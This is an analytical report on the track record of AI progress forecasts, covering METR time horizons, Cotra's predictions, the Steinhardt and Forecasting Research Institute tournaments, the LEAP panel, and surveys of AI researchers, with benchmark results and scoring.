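Understanding AI explains that METR measures a model's ability by finding easy tasks it can do and harder ones it can't. By February 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for the best models. It had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

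The data on how long tasks take people are also weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026.

The update of 20 November by Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal reported that the best models can now do about a working week of human work, or roughly 40 hours, which would be near Cotra's 80th percentile. This result counts under the literal terms of her forecast, because METR published it before the deadline. But she made the forecast when METR was using other tasks, and the January revision had already shown how much changing the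 tasks can alter a model's time horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much the time horizons depend on the human times. METR treats each human time as exact, although some are averages of a few successful attempts and others are estimates. Also counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the reported time horizon was 24 hours, the true one could then be anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours, a wider range than Cotra's 15 to 40.

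In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so a question about how fast the time horizon doubles should be easier to settle than one about its length. The doubling time still depends on the tasks, though, and the new set METR introduced in January shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by about a fifth.

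Cotra warned in March that the unit itself may stop making sense. A one-hour task, such as finding a single bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that people can do at the same time. METR already says that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably handles two weeks of work might handle projects of almost any length, and a forecast of 500 hours would mean little more than one of 100. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

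### The letter and the spirit came apart

In January 2026 Cotra also gave AI about a 20% chance of writing from scratch, within the year, a paper that could appear in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified. Cotra announced that AI had reached the milestone, but several people disagreed, saying the agents could do the mathematics but couldn't explain it well enough to write the paper on their own.

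Cotra then called the outcome ambiguous. Her forecast used the words "write a paper", which favors her critics. But she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, and in that sense she considered the forecast beaten. Because she had given the milestone a 20% chance, her Brier penalty is 0.64 if it counts as reached and 0.04 if it doesn't. She leaned toward the reading that worsened her score, which makes her judgment easier to trust than most people's verdicts on their own predictions.

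Cotra also gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, the food and the cake. By August AI seemed able to do each part, but she knew of no documented case of AI doing the whole job. She asked two AI models whether it had happened. One answered that it probably had, without anyone recording it, and the other answered that it hadn't. Setting up an AI to do all of it might take more effort than anyone would spend on a children's party, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that AI couldn't do it. Cotra left the outcome as unclear.

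### A vote share reported as a probability

The best-documented dispute is over a forecast about 2030, made roughly five years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute showed its LEAP panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In its first results, published in 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

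A reader of the announcement raised two objections. The first was that panelists had to pick the scenario closest to reality. The rapid scenario could be the closest of the three even if AI never wrote a prizewinning novel, so the result did not measure the chance that everything in its description would happen.

The second objection was more serious. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, which is a forecast of vote share. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, and nobody could work out the 90% from the 55% alone. Similarly, a panelist might have been certain that the 2030 panel would split 23% for rapid, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow. That person would have answered 23% for rapid while believing there was no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

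The original wording was nearly right in one sense. If panelists reported the average share they expected, 23% is the probability that a randomly chosen panelist will pick the rapid scenario in 2030. It would also be the probability that the panel picks that scenario if the panel were sure to be unanimous. But experts who disagree this much about the future will probably also disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened, and panelists weren't asked how sure they were of the split they predicted.

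The institute accepted both points. It first agreed to say that the scenarios were only the best match, and by late November 2025 it had rewritten the result in its report and announcement. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A second critic, the blogger titotal, talked to the institute about the error and published a full account of it. The numbers stayed the same, but anyone who had quoted them as the odds of rapid progress had misinterpreted them.

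### Remedies and what they cost

The usual precaution is to name the source that will decide the question. Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report, so she didn't have to argue about what AI could really do. But this meant she was also forecasting which models METR would evaluate in time. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Forecasters can also name the exact version of a test, which would have settled what counted on OSWorld. But that version keeps its known errors, and companies may stop publishing scores on it once a corrected version exists.

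A fallback rule sets how a question is resolved if its source fails. The easiest rule is to void the question, as the survey's organizers did with persuasion, but this can distort the record. In late 2025 about a dozen METR staff members forecast what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average they gave a roughly 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer, because METR had so few tasks longer than eight hours. If METR had run out of hard tasks, it would have been because of rapid progress, so voiding the question would have hidden the errors of those who expected slow progress. When a measure has a ceiling, it is better to record a result such as "above 16 hours". That would show that a forecast of 10 hours was too low, although it wouldn't show whether a forecast of 24 hours or 100 was closer.

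An outside judge can decide cases that the rules don't cover. But judges take time and usually want to be paid, and forecasters have to predict how the judge will read the question as well as what AI will do. In LEAP's 2030 vote, the panel will be the judge, so the institute didn't need to define exactly when progress counts as rapid. However, panelists will be voting on a question that they or their colleagues forecast, and may be tempted to decide that those forecasts came true. Having the question's author rule on borderline cases as they come up takes less time and money. The calculator ban on MATH was such a ruling, and copying it into the new question would have prevented the dispute.

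## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2025

Two contests shaped expectations of how well people can forecast AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included some questions about AI. Forecasters in both contests badly underestimated AI performance on several benchmarks. Steinhardt's first questions closed in under a year, but the tournament's AI questions ran for two to three years, so only his contest directly tests one-year forecasting.

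### Steinhardt's first year

Steinhardt ran the contest from August to the end of September 2021 on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. For each of four benchmarks, forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, with more for the later dates. Participants entered whole probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their best guesses.

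When the contest opened, the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9%. The benchmark's creators had tested computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%, according to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The creators had also written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, was 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. The other two benchmarks were Adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still recognizes small pictures after someone has altered them to fool it, and Something Something v2, which tests whether a system recognizes actions in short videos.

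The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% in June 2022, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions, and the forecasters had considered even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected. Progress was slower than they expected on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests how well image classifiers handle images altered to fool them. They had forecast 70.4%.

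The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. Their forecast was still poor, because people who enter a whole distribution are supposed to leave room for a sudden jump, and these forecasters left almost none. The difference one day made also shows that a single benchmark result on a single date is weak evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

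Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without the limit. For MATH, however, he was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the 2026 MATH score using software that allowed any distribution. The June 2022 score was already at about their 75th percentile for 2026.

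A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters might have anticipated the jump on MATH by looking at how scores usually change after researchers introduce a benchmark. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly the same jump. The reader admitted to having thought of this afterwards, and one example isn't a base rate. Still, when few people have tried a benchmark, forecasters can know in advance that a low score may mean only that nobody has worked on it yet.

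### Steinhardt grades himself

Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the paid forecasters. He had no written forecasts to prove it, but he remembered being surprised in 2021 that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what AI could do.

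On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023. The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated the first and underestimated the second. A good forecaster would hope for results like these, but someone whose ranges were much too wide would also see most outcomes land near the middle, and two results are too few to tell which explanation is right. Steinhardt also pointed out that the sample was small.

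He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. On MMLU he had expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, and it did. On MATH he had listed several possible improvements and guessed that only some would happen, but nearly all did. He had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. He had also assumed that each new record would build on everything in the last one, but the new record holder beat Minerva after training on 1.5 billion words and symbols of mathematical text, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

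On the day Steinhardt published his forecasts, Metaculus, the crowd platform, had nearly the same distributions, and he judged that it did slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, a month longer. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, which Steinhardt said at the time looked too low, because simply combining two published advances would give about 74%.

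Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about level at the top overall, followed by the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is less solid than the ends because it relies on Metaculus's forecasts instead of actual results. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't score its participants. Instead he used Metaculus's newest forecast for 2024 to calculate the chance that the result would be above each group's 95th percentile. That chance should be about 5%. For the superforecasters it was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU, and for the experts 15% and 30%. The tournament's results later supported his order, with the experts ahead of the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

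Steinhardt thought better of the experts after they did well in the tournament. His poor opinion in 2022 had come from hallway conversations, whereas experts in the tournament wrote down numbers and could earn some money for accuracy. He guessed that people try harder under those conditions, and concluded that experts' written forecasts deserve more trust than their casual remarks. He also allowed that experts who enter a tournament may be better forecasters than those who don't. Nobody asked the same experts in both settings, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

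One participant in both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did. Everyone else was trying to predict a number that OpenAI already had. This is common with short horizons, since a company may already have part of next year's result, and the people who have seen it usually aren't free to forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

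The second contest ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, mainly to learn how likely these were to cause a catastrophe by 2100 and whether participants who disagreed could persuade one another.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organizers, describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw what the others had concluded. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions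 about catastrophes, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that because nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about human extinction, the tournament's prizes rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and correct guesses about what other participants would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that despite these incentives, neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

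Only some of the tournament's 80 experts specialized in AI, because the group covered all of the tournament's subjects. Only about ten specialized in nuclear risk, for example. The AI experts also weren't necessarily people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, recalled in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organizers had chosen experts for having respectable publications on some catastrophic risk. He met only a small share of the participants, so others may have known more about machine learning. He also complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly, and would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements.

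### How they did on AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* gave the first scores for the 38 questions that had resolved. It singled out four AI results. Three were scores on the language benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long passages. The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition for top high school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had given to what happened.

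| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All of these forecasts were for more than a year ahead. The participants stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Olympiad result came nearly three years later. For the benchmarks, the institute gives a deadline of June 2025, although Steinhardt, who examined the forecasts in 2023, said they were for 2024. With either date, the horizon was roughly two to three years.

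The benchmark rows make the forecasts look worse than they were. Participants were forecasting a score, so each percentage is presumably the probability they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. For well-calibrated forecasters, that probability averages 50%, not 100%. On this reading, the three results fell at about the experts' 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles, which are ordinary misses inside an 80% interval. The superforecasters' misses are harder to excuse, with the results at about their 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles.

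All three results were on the high side of the forecasts, but they came from the same language models. They may therefore count as one surprise, like the benchmarks in the 2025 survey, and the Olympiad as a second.

The Olympiad question is the clearest failure because the event either happened or didn't. The Brier penalty is about 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.84 for the experts' 8.6%, so the groups look almost equally bad even though the experts thought gold was nearly four times as likely. A logarithmic score separates them more, at about 3.8 and 2.5. But events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, and one question can't show that the experts' forecast was wrong.

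The groups also forecast the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $63 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. The experts had forecast about $65 million, which was close to GPT-4's cost, though someone could still spend more in the year or more that remained. The forecasts for 2030 looked much weaker. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected that year's largest run to cost only $100 to $180 million, and GPT-4 had reached at least a third of that seven years early. The experts had started out much higher and came down after talking to the others, so the discussion seems to have made the better-informed group's forecast worse.

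The tournament's data can't show whether that was typical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people gave both a first and a final forecast on the shorter-range questions for the project to track whether the groups converged. He called this a flaw of the project. The published results include only final forecasts.

### Equal accuracy, and two simple rules that did better

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations of individuals' scores, which could easily be due to chance.

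The overall tie is consistent with the table because the four AI results made up only about a tenth of the questions. The rest covered subjects such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, where the superforecasters did not trail the experts in the same way. The tie is therefore weak evidence about whom to trust on AI. The AI rows are more relevant and favor the experts, but four results are too few to settle the matter.

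Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Yet individual participants did not beat two baselines that need no skill, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Finley's tornadoes were also unlikely events, but AI benchmark scores change quickly. The experts' median forecast for MATH was 80%, and if the result was higher, as the table implies, they missed by less than 20 points. Predicting no change from Minerva's 50.3% would have missed by about 30 points or more. The overall failure to beat the baselines is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasting. The trend line is the harder baseline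 to beat on AI questions, and the institute hasn't reported that comparison separately for them.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that moves a forecast from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", but none that they beat the trend. The median can't correct an error that most people share. On the Olympiad, both groups gave gold less than a 10% chance on average, so combining their forecasts would also have given a low probability.

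### Too optimistic about hydrogen

The participants greatly overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which is 60 times the actual amount.

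In all of these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have done better on AI because they knew the field. Or specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technologies they study, and in 2022 AI happened to be the one that met their expectations. Two fields are too few to show which explanation is right. If it is the second, AI experts' forecasts would likely be too optimistic in a year when progress slows.

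The climate results also make it harder to attribute the AI misses to general caution about new technology. Benchmark scores can jump after a single paper from one laboratory, as MATH scores did in June 2022. A carbon capture plant needs permits, money and years of construction, so forecasters who rely on optimistic plans will usually predict its completion too early.

### No guide to who is right about extinction

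The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. But participants who did well on the 38 short-range questions held much the same views about long-range risks as those who did badly. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

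The short-range record therefore doesn't favor either side. The individuals who forecast more accurately were no more worried about extinction than the others. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that the superforecasters' poor showing on benchmarks discredits their low estimates of extinction risk, though the argument has some merit because both sets of forecasts concern the same technology. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They apparently didn't expect the next few years to be unusual, so unusual developments in those years couldn't confirm their forecasts.

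A later project by the institute supports the same conclusion. Part debate and part tournament, it brought together 22 people on two sides, one estimating the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best question they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

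The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. It will be a useful test of forecasts made about eight years ahead.

### What people took from the contests

Planned Obsolescence concluded in 2023 that language models had surprised most experts and would soon surprise them again. It asked researchers to write down their forecasts for 2024 and 2025. When the tournament's scores came out, a Vox headline (2025) declared that the experts who had tried to forecast AI progress "were all wrong". By then, people commonly assumed that any AI forecast, especially a sober one, would be too low.

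Little evidence supports that assumption. The largest miss at a horizon of under a year was on MATH, and if the question had closed a day earlier, the miss would have been small and in the other direction. The following year, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were close to the results on both language benchmarks. The tournament's participants made their forecasts two to three years ahead, before ChatGPT led most people to take language models seriously. Epoch AI found that enthusiasts' median forecasts for 2025, made one year ahead, were mostly close to the results.

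## Surveys of AI researchers and standing expert panels

Tournaments attract people who enjoy forecasting, so finding out what AI researchers in general expect requires writing to thousands of them. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the research project AI Impacts, lists four such surveys that the project ran in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580).

The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything, which nobody can grade yet. But researchers also gave dates for narrower tasks, and some of those dates have passed. Most of these forecasts look five or more years ahead, so they mainly test whether researchers have a good sense of the field's pace.

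### Scoring the 2016 survey

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible if a lab could get AI to do it within a year. Levermore graded the median answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for labs to demonstrate feasible tasks, so he graded the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. The researchers had expected about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21.

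The researchers judged the overall pace well, but their forecasts for individual tasks added almost nothing. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the researchers did. A tougher comparison is someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to be done but had no idea which, and so gave every task a 28% chance. That person would have scored 0.22.

Levermore's method somewhat understated the researchers' accuracy. For writing good Python code, their median forecasts were a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten. He counted this as 10%, although the researchers would probably have said about 25% for five and a half years. He estimated that his shortcuts raised the score by 5 to 10%, so a finer method might have given 0.19 or 0.20.

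He also tested whether the researchers' dates tended to be too early or too late. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.27, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Shifting the dates by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 (later) and 0.24 (sooner). The actual forecasts scored better than all four. However, the 1.2 test for later dates is weaker than it looks, because people answer in round numbers. For 17 of the 32 tasks, the median date for either a 10% or a 50% chance was exactly five years. Multiplying by 1.2 turns five years into six, which pushes all 17 past the cutoff.

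When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as weak evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles would be about 0.27, so the researchers' real advantage was smaller.

The biggest uncertainty is which tasks AI had done. Levermore was 90% confident that it had done between 7 and 15 of them. Changing the outcome of a task forecast at 10% from "not done" to "done" adds 0.025 to the score. The score could therefore range from about 0.14, which would be good, to about 0.34, which is worse than guessing at random.

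The forecasts were also too late in some fields and too early in others. Six of the ten completed tasks had a 50% date of 2026, so they arrived more than three years early. These included transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Four other tasks were overdue: folding laundry, playing StarCraft, playing Angry Birds, and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play. Moving every forecast earlier would have improved the language forecasts but worsened those for games and robots.

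### How the question changes the answer

Some of the overdue tasks may have been feasible all along, without any lab choosing to attempt them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that writes code, but few to build AI that beats the best Angry Birds players. The lack of a demonstration is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one, which proves that a task was feasible, probably for some months beforehand.

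Researchers' dates also depend on how the question is framed. Half the respondents get a probability and supply a year, while the other half get a year and supply a probability. The two groups gave inconsistent answers. Levermore notes that in 2016 the first group expected a 50% chance of an AI-written top-forty song within ten years, while the second group gave it 27.5%. He scored only the first group's answers, because the second group's shortest period was ten years and its forecasts didn't fall due until 2026.

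The gap was still there in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that respondents expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years when asked one version of the question, and within 34 years when asked the other. They don't know which is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, it's hard to see why the two dates would be 69 years apart.

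To get a headline date from one of these surveys, analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment. The headline date therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices.

### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks. Each respondent answered questions on four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing several valuable tasks by 2028. These included building a payment processing site from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician.

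By early December 2026, with up to two years left, the two computing tasks looked feasible. In 2025 an AI system scored above the level of human experts on RE-Bench's machine learning problems, and by November 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a working week. Neither result directly tests the survey's tasks, but a payment site or a routine fine-tuning job is well within that range. The song is harder to settle because the answer depends on who is listening and how well they know the artist. Researchers' dates were therefore reasonable or a little late for the practical computing tasks, but wrong by decades for mathematics.

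Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers had already moved their expected dates earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks on both lists and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, and because a year had also passed, the expected wait was about two years shorter. The expected date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, after shifting by only one year over the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so researchers look to have been reacting to progress that had surprised them.

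A common complaint about these surveys is that most researchers don't reply. In 2023 AI Impacts invited around 20,000 people, and 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a response rate of about 10% for a survey of that size. A similar survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to join or stay away. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

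Response rates still differed between groups. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond gave dates for machines outperforming humans that were 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A fuller response from them would have made the survey's overall forecast only slightly earlier.

### A panel that answers every month

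The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) fixes several of these problems by asking the same people to forecast figures that will later be published. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Panelists see the latest known value and the resolution rules. They explain their reasoning and, for quantities, usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, plus prizes for accuracy. The median superforecaster nevertheless spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

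The first three surveys, in 2025, drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were a broad group of 119 people from policy organizations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Many are prominent, and ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. But only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

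Recruiting such people is difficult. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the organizers' recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, and the share was 3.5% for those in industry. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, and the results barely changed. But reweighting can't show what the lab employees who declined would have said, and they are the people most likely to have seen next year's models.

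The four kinds of expert gave very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the groups and found statistically significant differences in 7.8%, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more skeptical than people who work in AI. Individual experts disagreed with each other much more than the groups did. About half the total spread in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

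Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts. Across 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant more progress, the two groups did not differ significantly in 69% of cases, and superforecasters expected less progress in 26%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

### How the panel has done so far

Because LEAP began in June 2025, few of its questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already passed several of the forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians for the 80% time horizon. Most of the later scores in the table come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath here means the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

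| Question | When the panel answered | Best score at the time | Median expert's forecast | Score since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 31% | 40% at the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 7% | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
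| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 7% | 33% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Apr.–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |

Experts did respectably on the half-year forecast for FrontierMath. The median expert missed by 9 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 21. The result fell just inside the typical expert's 25th-to-75th percentile range of about 23% to 41%. The public's median forecast of 27% was further off.

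The longer forecasts were too low because the experts expected progress to slow. FrontierMath scores had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches about 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027, well above the experts' forecast of 55% for the later date. Some panelists argued that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat part of an S-curve. Others correctly expected progress to speed up, because benchmark scores tend to climb fastest in the middle of the range. By September 2026 the best score had passed 93%, the typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030.

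The median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, with a horizon of about a year, was 14%. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, the level that the median expert expected at the end of 2030. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the gap was small in absolute terms. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, although not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast implied. By the end of the year the best score was 53%, or eight problems, which is harder to attribute to the small size of the test.

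The median forecasts of the time horizon from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days. If the 80% horizon grows about as fast as the 50% horizon, that is slower than the slowest of METR's January trends, which had a doubling time of 197 days.

METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open. Todd dates the achievement to April, so some panelists may have been predicting a level that an existing model had already reached. The 50% horizon had risen to about a working week by November, so the 80% horizon is very likely now well past 3.5 hours.

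Todd concludes that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. LEAP gives this only limited support. The two groups had similar medians on FrontierMath, and the superforecasters' median for the time horizon was slightly higher. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and a median of 2037 for the public.

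One apparent underestimate came from bad data. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of US work hours by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the organizers had told panelists that the 2024 share was 2%, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. Panelists had therefore overestimated growth, forecasting that AI use at work would double when it grew by about 40%.

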